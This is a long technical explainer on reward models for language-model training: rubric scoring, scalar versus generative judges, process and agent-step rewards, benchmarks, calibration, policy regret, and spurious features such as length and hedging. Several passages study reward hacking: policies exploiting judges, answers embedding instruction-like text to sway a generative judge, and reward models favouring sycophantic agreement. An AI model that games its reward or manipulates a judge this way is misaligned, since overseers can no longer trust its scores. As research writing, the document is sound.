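The ranking depends on which criteria are on the list. Suppose a developer adds "includes a practical tip" and "opens in a friendly tone", each with a weight of 4. C satisfies both and A satisfies neither, so C now scores 11/18, or 0.61, and A scores 10/18, or 0.56. A policy trained on this rubric would learn that pleasantries can make up for bad advice. One remedy is to give a score of zero to any answer that fails the most important criterion, which here is giving the right advice. A stricter rule rewards an answer only if it satisfies every criterion, but then B, which is correct, gets no more reward than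 D.

Experts write reliable rubrics but are expensive, so many developers use a language model to write a rubric for each prompt. Showing the model two candidates of different quality helps it produce criteria that separate them, though these criteria may not separate other candidates. A fixed rubric can also become less useful during training as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric's wording. Some methods rewrite the criteria based on the policy's latest outputs, but this takes more computation and can make training less stable.

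Checking criteria one at a time takes more compute as the list grows. Developers can instead give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one score, which did better than the formula in an experiment that the survey cites. However, a single score doesn't show them which criterion decided the result.

### Do generative models still trail scalar ones?

Lambert says that generative models tend to do worse than scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks. Newer results support this for general language models prompted to act as judges. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. Skywork's scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, chose the better answer in 69.97% of pairs, compared with 69.77% for Qwen3-235B, a general model almost thirty times larger. The scalar model also scored 58.0% for the consistency of its rankings, while Qwen3-235B scored 16.3%.

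The result changes when both kinds of model learn from the same preferences. In the GRAM experiment, the scalar model did better on new pairs from the same source as its training data, and the generative model did better on RewardBench, whose pairs came from other sources. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained both kinds from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found the generative one significantly better on two ranking benchmarks. However, the generative model could also learn from people's written reasons in the dataset, which the scalar loss could not use, so part of its lead may come from this extra information.

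The results of Liu and colleagues' comparison depend heavily on the task. Both models in the table started from Gemma 2 and used similar data, and the generative model wrote one judgement.

| Benchmark | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat, safety and reasoning | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| PPE Preference: choices made by users | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE Correctness: tasks with checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
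| RMB: helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

The researchers suggest that the scalar model detects hidden signs that a solution is correct, while the generative model has to work through the solution and may not be able to do so. When they gave the generative model the correct answers, its score on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8 to 91.6.

The older finding therefore no longer holds in general. A trained generative model can match or beat a scalar model of the same size, particularly on unfamiliar data, but a good scalar model is still competitive with much larger prompted judges.

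### From better rankings to better policies

In the RRC experiment, the generative model lost most of its advantage when the researchers used it for reinforcement learning. They blame the way developers turn its verdicts into scores. Usually, the model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the reward is the probability it gives to the letter that stands for the answer being scored. As with judge labels, writing out the reasoning first pushes that probability close to 0 or 1. If five of eight answers beat the reference, all five get almost the same reward, however much they differ in quality.

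The researchers instead compare the policy's answers with one another and count wins. If the reward model ranks the four pasta answers correctly, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. Repeated votes make each comparison more reliable, and when the verdicts form a cycle, the method discards the verdicts with the least support. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 calls to the reward model, while comparing each answer with two fixed anchor answers takes 16.

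Using win counts instead of probabilities raised the policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on a newer version of ArenaHard. The paper argues that win counts also reflect how much the answers differ in quality. They do so only roughly, because four nearly equal answers and four very different ones can both get counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a judge that is more accurate can train a worse policy. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes about stories and used its verdicts as reference labels to train smaller judges. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often at every size. But when the researchers used the judges' verdicts to train policies with online DPO, the verdict-only judges produced the better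 policy in seven of eight settings, according to the same reference model. At their best, the policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

One reasoning judge agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy. Among judges that give only a verdict, larger ones helped. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the best rating from 1488 to 1719.

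These results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the others by imitation, so the judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The reference model gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may favour policies trained by similar judges. A different judge preferred the stories from the verdict-only runs in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

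### Computing cost and manipulation

A scalar model scores an answer in one pass through the network. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that this takes much less compute than generating text. A generative model uses more compute the longer its judgement is. Suppose a prompt and one answer together contain 400 tokens, so a scalar model reads 800 tokens to score two answers. A generative model might read 900, including its instructions, and write a judgement of 500. Reading and writing a token take roughly the same arithmetic, so one judgement takes about 1.75 times as much compute as the two scalar scores, and eight judgements take about 14 times as much.

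The delay can matter more than the amount of computation, because the model has to write its 500 tokens one after another. Running eight judgements in parallel adds little delay. Liu and colleagues still name efficiency as the main obstacle to using their model in large-scale reinforcement learning. *CAMEL* (2026) proposes a compromise: the model writes out its reasoning only when its confidence in its first verdict is low.

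Written reasons let developers see why a candidate won, but they don't make a reward model hard to manipulate. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the same judge model before the judge was fine-tuned. Across the eight main settings, ratings fell from their peak by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 points with verdict-only judges. In one run with a verdict-only judge, though, 94% of the stories at the policy's highest-rated point shared the same opening line.

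A generative model also reads each candidate as part of its prompt, so a candidate can include text that works as an instruction, such as a claim that experts have already approved the answer. Raychev and colleagues did not test scalar models, so their experiments don't show which type is easier to exploit.

### Scoring the next step

For a long solution, a single score at the end gives little information about where things went wrong. A process reward model treats the problem and the steps so far as the state, and the next step as the candidate. It predicts the probability pᵢ that step i is correct. With a label yᵢ of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss for a solution with K steps is

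loss = −Σ [ yᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ) ], summing over i = 1 to K.

An outcome reward model uses the same kind of loss but gives every part of the solution the label of the final answer. Suppose a cook buys three packets of pasta at €1.20 each, pays with a €5 note and wants to know the change. The policy's solution contains a subtraction error.

| Step | Predicted probability | Step label | Loss | Outcome label | Loss |
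|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1.20 = 3.60 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 5.00 − 3.60 = 1.60 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| The change is €1.60 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

When a solution fails despite a correct first step, the outcome label penalises the reward model most for scoring that step as correct. With enough solutions this averages out, because correct first steps also appear in solutions that succeed, but step labels mark directly which steps are correct.

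Developers put a marker at the end of each step and calculate the loss only there. Lambert notes that many label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. The model can score every step of a complete solution in one pass through the network. It needs more computation to score steps during generation, for instance to choose the best of several possible next steps before the policy continues.

To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores, commonly by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Multiplying the scores penalises longer solutions. For example, ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while three steps at 0.90 each give 0.73, even though each step in the longer solution scores higher.

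### Where step labels come from

People can label the steps. OpenAI's PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. In that paper, a reward model trained on step labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained on outcomes. The labels are expensive because annotators have to follow the mathematics and judge every step.

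*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids human labels by having a language model complete the solution several times from each step. A program then compares the final answers with the known one. If 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the step's label is 6/8 = 0.75. Another version labels a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Eight continuations give a rough estimate. If 6 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 93%. The method also takes a lot of compute. Continuing eight times from every step of a solution with ten equal-length steps means generating about 360 more steps.

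A more basic problem is that the label measures the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is correct. In the pasta example, a continuation might correct the subtraction and arrive at €1.40. If 6 of 8 continuations do this, the wrong step gets a label of 0.75, or 1 under the stricter version. Wrong steps can also score well when a later mistake cancels the first, or when the final answer is easy to guess. A correct step scores badly if the model writing the continuations can't finish the problem. Lambert distinguishes process reward models from *value functions*, which predict future reward from the current state, and a continuation label is much closer to what a value function predicts.

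This problem probably grows as language models improve, because a model that often corrects errors will give high labels to the steps that contain them. Comparing the success rate before and after a step helps, since a drop from 8/8 to 6/8 suggests that the step made success less likely. But with only eight continuations, a drop of that size could easily be random.

A judge model can instead read the solution and mark the wrong steps, though it is subject to the usual judge errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared step labels from continuations, judge models and humans. Continuation labels generally produced weaker process reward models than judge or human labels did, and those models generalised less well. The team got better results by keeping only solutions for which the judge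 and the continuations agreed about where the error was.

### Actions by agents

The same approach applies to agents, which are language models that use software tools or operate a computer. The state includes the user's request, the actions so far and their outputs, such as search results or a screenshot. A candidate is a possible next action, such as a click, a typed command or a call to a booking service. If a user asks an agent to move a hut reservation from Saturday to Sunday, the candidates might be to open the reservation, cancel it, or check whether Sunday is free. Checking first is better than cancelling, because the hut may be full on Sunday.

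Annotators or judge models can label each action, or they can compare two actions in the same state to produce an ordinary preference pair. A program can label the outcome, for example by checking whether the system now shows a Sunday reservation.

Continuations are harder to use for tasks where a model acts in an environment than in mathematics. Each one needs a fresh copy of the environment as it was after the action. Developers can copy a virtual computer, but they can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. Continuations are also slow. For a task with 30 actions, running eight continuations from every action would require about 3,480 further actions. At ten seconds each, that takes nearly ten hours of running time for one attempt at the task.

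The gap between success and correctness also matters more for agents. Opening the wrong menu wastes a few seconds, but deleting the wrong file may do permanent damage. Some actions are unacceptable even though they raise the chance of success, such as using someone else's password to reach the reservation, and outcome and continuation labels would both reward them. A rubric can handle this by letting a failed safety criterion override the other scores. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* also describes a method that scores the process only after confirming the outcome, so that a policy can't earn rewards for sensible-looking steps that never complete the task.

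Benchmarks from 2025 suggest that general models were not yet dependable judges of agents. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests judgements of individual steps in perception, planning and safety, and even the strongest multimodal models had limited success. *CUARewardBench* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests judgements of both whole attempts and single steps by agents that operate a computer. General vision-language models were better judges than models specialised in using computers, but they still made errors reading the screen and lacked knowledge of some software.

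## Testing a reward model before it is used

Developers can start by testing a reward model on labels they already have, which takes the fewest resources. If the model fails, they can skip the most informative tests, which optimize a policy using the model's scores.

### Held-out pairs

Before training the reward model, developers set aside some labelled pairs to test it on. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model gives the annotators' choice the higher score. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, and because annotators make errors, even the best reward model would score well below 100%.

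The comparisons should be split into training and test sets by prompt, so that all comparisons between outputs for the same prompt stay together. If "A over B" is in the training set and "A over C" is in the test set, the model has already learned something about A. The test set should also be large enough to detect small improvements. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way, so a one-point gain from a new recipe may well be chance.

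Public test sets can leak into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from one of its training sets because they overlapped with prompts in *RewardBench*, a 2024 collection of pairs that became the standard test.

### New prompts and RewardBench 2

Held-out pairs come from the same prompts, models and annotators as the training data, so testing on them reveals few of the errors a reward model would make on other data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, in which about 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users of chat assistants. They also checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common benchmarks for language models.

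| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often small | Two judge models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote of models, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a risky request wrongly | Rubrics, then by hand |
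| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | They checked the method, not each answer |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong, while several other answers are equally right | By hand |

For each prompt in the first five domains, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and passes if the good one scores highest, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time. A typical prompt in the sixth domain, Ties, asks for a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Because Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt.

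These are some of the highest scores in the paper:

| Model | Type | Overall | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit, 72B | Judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The general models here date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better as judges. Skywork's model still had the highest average among the models that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared on three reward-model benchmarks. The paper's rubric-based judge scored higher than Skywork's model on precise instructions (81.9 to 64.1) but lower on safety (72.4 to 96.7). A plain reward model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 22.4, no better than guessing, in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

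Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original *RewardBench*. Part of that drop comes from the format. If a model is right on 93% of pairs and its three comparisons were independent, it would get all three right only 80% of the time. The real figure is somewhat higher because the comparisons share the same good answer. Small differences in score are also unreliable in domains with few prompts. With 160 prompts, the margin of error on a score of 66 is about 7 points.

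### Other benchmarks

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and ignore style. In its hard tier, the wrong answer has the stylistic advantage. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that got 88.9% on the easy tier and 42.1% on the hard tier, below the 50% expected from guessing. A newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got 91.9% and 70.1%.

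*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 answers. One part records which answers users preferred, and the other uses questions with checkable answers from existing benchmarks. The paper also compares reward models' benchmark scores with the results of actual reinforcement learning. It finds that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated with worse policies.

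Including deliberately bad reward models in a comparison can make general benchmarks appear to agree more closely. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on *RM-Bench* and 0.89 with scores on the human-preference part of PPE. Three of the 17 were deliberately trained on reversed labels, and any sensible test would rank them last. Without those three, the correlation with the PPE scores falls to about 0.46.

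Specialised benchmarks may suit a specialised policy better, but the evidence is thin. *PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.70 with their best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for *RewardBench 2*. The reported p-values imply a sample of only nine reward models, too few to show that the difference is real. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests preferences that differ between users. It predicted results better than two rival benchmarks, but its rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

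A total score also doesn't show which qualities the reward model can detect. To find out, Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a small classifier on its last hidden state to predict one quality at a time. For one 13-billion-parameter model, the classifier chose between two labels and was right 90.9% of the time for coherence but only 54.5% for harmlessness. Developers who need a safe policy would want to know this before using the reward model.

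### The policy's own answers

Benchmark answers come from many models, but the reward model will score answers from only one policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much a reward model's results on these two kinds of answers can differ. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of public pairs and pairs sampled from the policy, and used a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward.

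| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on public pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who tested only on the public pairs would choose the first model, which is the least accurate on the answers it will have to score. To avoid this, the developer can sample a few hundred pairs from the policy, have annotators label them, and report accuracy on those pairs separately.

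### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often annotators agree with it. To check this, developers group held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its rate of agreement. The average mismatch, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

Suppose the model predicts 90% for a group of pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2, but annotators agree with it on only 75% of them, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. If the other groups show the same pattern, dividing every score by 2 corrects the predictions. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the answers doesn't change, but developers have to reset β to match the new scale.

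A well-calibrated reward model won't necessarily train a good policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with how well policies did under best-of-n, and 0.06 under reinforcement learning. Calibration matters most when developers use the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which pairs to send to annotators.

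### Rewording

A reward model should give nearly the same score to an answer and a paraphrase of it. *reWordBench* (2025) tests this by changing the inputs of *RewardBench* in ways that preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeats the test and counts 28 such changes, including paraphrasing by a language model and converting text to speech and back.

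Leading reward models lost much of their accuracy when their inputs were changed, and for some kinds of change they scored well below chance. In one case, changing a few words reversed the preference of a model then among the best on *RewardBench*. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on a set of difficult chat pairs, and also helped with kinds of change not included in that training.

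Developers can run a small version of this test on their own pairs. For example, they might reword pasta answer A as "Yes. Water boils at roughly 90 °C at that height, so allow a few more minutes." If A scored 0.9 higher than C but the reworded A scores lower than C, the reward model was responding to the wording. Reversals between answers of nearly equal quality are less worrying.

### Best-of-n

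A best-of-n test measures how well the reward model selects answers, rather than how well it ranks answers that someone else selected. Developers sample, say, 16 answers to each new prompt, and people compare the highest-scoring one with a random one from the same 16 without knowing which is which. If people truly prefer the top answer 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons are usually enough to distinguish that rate from chance. At 55%, it takes about 800.

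Malik and colleagues ran this test with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers from a Tulu 3 policy on seven benchmarks. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on *RewardBench 2*, so those scores are a useful guide to how well a reward model will choose among answers. The researchers used a weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong policy on easy tasks.

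Best-of-n is also a mild test. Wen and colleagues give its KL divergence from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues let the policy move 6 to 10 nats. Reaching 6 nats with best-of-n would take about 1,100 answers per prompt. A reward model can therefore pass this test and still fail when training pushes the policy further.

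### A short training run

The last test is a brief run of reinforcement learning with the real policy and prompts. People then compare the trained policy's answers with the original policy's, or score both sets with a stronger measure, such as an answer key or an expert rubric. The reward model's own score can't show whether the answers improved, because training is designed to raise that score.

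Malik and colleagues did 17 such runs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each run trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. The table shows six of the reward models.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
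| Tulu | Tulu, poor training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. This reward model started from a different base model than the policy did. When the base model and training prompts both matched the policy's, nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Training the reward model only on Skywork's data, which changed the prompts but not the base model, lowered the policy's score by a few points.

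Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training, so the mismatch in base models was smaller than it sounds. A smaller KL penalty didn't close the gap. But the experiment used one policy and only three reward models with the other base, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other setups. The reported results also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline.

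One recommendation is to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. This means training a base model from the policy's family on the same data and including prompts like those in the policy's training run.

### How well accuracy predicts policy regret

*Policy regret* is how much less true reward a policy earns when developers train it against the reward model instead of the true reward. Suppose a policy starts with an average true reward of 0.5. Training against the true reward would raise it to 1.5, but training against the reward model raises it to only 1.2. The policy gains 0.7 instead of 1.0, so the regret is 0.3, or 30% of the possible improvement.

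Nobody can train directly against people's true preferences, so Wen and colleagues simulated them with ten reward models, trained on the same data but each with a different share of the labels reversed. Each model served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies with very different regret.

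How useful accuracy was depended on the test pairs. The most informative pairs for best-of-n had a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO had a very good answer and a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards better answers. A test set for reinforcement learning should therefore include pairs in which both answers are decent. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects.

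Testing on answers from the policy itself didn't consistently improve the predictions, which seems to contradict Razin and colleagues' findings. The difference may come from how the reward models were made. The researchers reversed random labels, which makes a model worse everywhere, so almost any test set reveals the damage. Razin and colleagues trained their models on different kinds of answers, so each was strong on some kinds and weak on others, which is closer to how real reward models behave.

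Wen and colleagues also asked whether a test set should have more prompts or more answers per prompt. With a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two, so they repeated the experiment with a fixed number of noisy pairwise labels. For best-of-n, extra answers per prompt still improved the prediction of regret, though the gains shrank quickly when there were few labels. For PPO, extra answers had no clear advantage. A few answers per prompt is reasonable for a best-of-n test, and there is little reason to collect long rankings.

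### When an accurate model teaches slowly

Accuracy counts only whether the order is right. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives pasta answer A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and that their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Three reward models all use a scale from −1 to 1:

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Pairs in the right order |
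|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 |
| Tiny gaps | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3 of 3 |
| Wide gaps, one mistake | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

The second model uses nearly its whole scale to separate all three answers from gibberish that the policy never writes. *Reward variance* measures this problem. It is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. Here it is 0.61 for the first model and 0.00024 for the second.

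In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each step changes an answer's log-weight by the step size times π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − mean score). With a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, one step has these effects:

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.70 |
| Wide gaps | 27.6% | 34.9% | 37.5% | 0.90 |
| Tiny gaps | 20.1% | 30.1% | 49.7% | 0.70 |
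| Wide gaps, one mistake | 24.8% | 22.8% | 52.4% | 0.72 |

A policy improves more when trained on the flawed reward model than on the perfectly accurate one with tiny gaps between rewards. Training longer also helps less when there is a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, even the best possible policy under the tiny-gap model gives A only 26% of the time, compared with over 99.9% under the flawed one.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on a version of the true reward that shrank the gaps between answers' scores without changing their order. True reward rose much more slowly than with less accurate learned reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models raised true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With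 longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

After one round, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built as an extreme case, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure its usual size.

High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough either. Of four public reward models, the least accurate had the most widely spread scores for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gain in its own score, but not in the true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy, because a reward model that separates one policy's typical answers may give another policy's answers nearly the same score. This could help explain why a matching base mattered in Malik and colleagues'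 runs, though neither team tested that.

Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. GRPO's rescaling would also make the first two models in the example equivalent, but it amplifies small random errors along with small real differences, so training with a reward model that leaves tiny gaps between scores is still risky.

### Low error with high regret

A reward model can also separate typical answers well, score almost perfectly on a test set, and still ruin the policy trained on it. For example, the four pasta answers could keep their original scores, all correct, while the reference policy from the first section also gives a fifth answer, E, once in a thousand times. E's true reward is −3, but the reward model scores it 8.

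Fewer than 0.3% of random pairs of different answers contain the overrated answer E, so accuracy is above 99.7%. Yet at β = 1 the optimal policy gives E 52% of the time, and the average true reward drops from 0.50 to −0.92. If the reward model had scored E correctly, the average would have risen to 1.38. Accuracy weights errors by how common they are before training, but training makes overrated answers more common.

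Wen and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". A larger test set from the same policy is an inefficient way to find answers like E, because 1,000 pairs would contain E only about three times. A short training run reveals such answers much faster, because the policy starts to produce them.

### Acceptance checklist

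The thresholds below are rules of thumb, and no study has validated them as a set.

| Number to compute | Bad value | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs, split by prompt | Near 50%, or far below accuracy on the training pairs | Check the labels and the text format, or train for fewer epochs |
| Accuracy on new prompts, by subject | Near chance in any subject the policy will face | Add labelled pairs from that subject |
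| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | More than 5 points below held-out accuracy | Label pairs sampled from the policy and refit |
| Expected calibration error | Above 5 points | Divide the scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs, then reset β |
| Clear preferences that reverse after rewording | More than 1 in 20 | Add paraphrases to the training data |
| Reward variance on the policy's answers, with all models on one scale | Far below that of other available reward models | Add pairs of typical answers that differ in quality |
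| People's preference for the best of 16 over a random answer | Margin of error includes 50% | Read the chosen answers, label the failures and refit |
| Quality after a short training run, judged independently | Flat or falling while the reward model's score rises | Stop, check that base and prompts match the policy's, and label the new answers |

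## Surface features that reward models wrongly reward

A *spurious feature* is a property, such as length, that is correlated with answers being labelled good but doesn't make an answer good. A reward model that has learned to reward length and confidence may score pasta answer C, which gives wrong advice, above the short, correct answer A.

### How a surface feature enters the scores

A reward model can learn to reward length even if annotators always choose the better answer. Suppose the better answer is longer in 70% of pairs because careful answers tend to contain more detail. The reward model can measure length almost perfectly, but its estimate of quality picks the better answer in only 75% of pairs on ordinary subjects and 65% on hard ones.

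If the two signals err independently, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each signal adds the logarithm of its odds of being right to the score gap:

| Signal | Points to the better answer | Adds to the score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 70% | 0.85 |
| Quality estimate, ordinary subject | 75% | 1.10 |
| Quality estimate, hard subject | 65% | 0.62 |

When the quality estimate favours A and length favours C, the reward model scores A higher by 0.25 on an ordinary subject and C higher by 0.23 on a hard one. Favouring the longer answer on hard subjects is the better choice on the training pairs, because the longer answer is better in 56% of the hard pairs where the two signals conflict. But a policy can make any answer longer, and length then stops being evidence of quality.

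Annotators' preference for assertive answers strengthens the link. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that raters who struggle to evaluate a complex answer may take its length as a sign of thoroughness. They also cite evidence that process reward models score longer reasoning steps higher even when the logic is the same.

### Tests on five reward models

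*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several of these biases. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training pipeline but start from different language models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Reward model | Picks a short correct answer over a wrong one | Picks a long correct answer over a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a wrong suggestion |
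|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |

To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times, and kept one correct and one wrong solution to each. The same language model then padded the correct solutions, raising their average length from 171 words to 477. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words. A reward model without a length bias would pick the correct solution equally often whether or not it was padded.

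DeBERTa did no better than guessing unless the correct solution was much longer than the wrong one. The four newer models had the opposite bias and picked the padded solution less often. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Preferring the shorter of two correct solutions is reasonable, but these models often ranked a wrong solution above a padded correct one.

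On RewardBench 2, however, all four newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers there may contain more useful material, whereas the words added in the mathematics test didn't change the result.

### Hedging and position

The next test compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four sets of questions with known answers. Ideally, a direct correct answer would score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

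When both answers were wrong, the same model scored the hedged version higher in 0.7% of mathematics pairs. Training on such scores discourages a policy from expressing doubt, because doing so lowers the reward whether or not the answer is right.

The researchers also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which level the reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that choice correlated with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. The highest correlation was 0.35, for Skywork's Llama model, and DeBERTa's was almost zero.

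The order of options in a question also affects scores, even though the reward model scores one answer at a time. When a question listed four options, moving the correct option changed how often the reward model scored it highest. In questions that listed the options in a sentence, moving the correct option from first to last changed this rate by 24.3 points for Skywork's Llama model on mathematics, but made no difference on a set of mixed reasoning tasks. DeBERTa generally favoured the last option and the newer models the first.

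### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user rather than answer accurately. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that preference models often score an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

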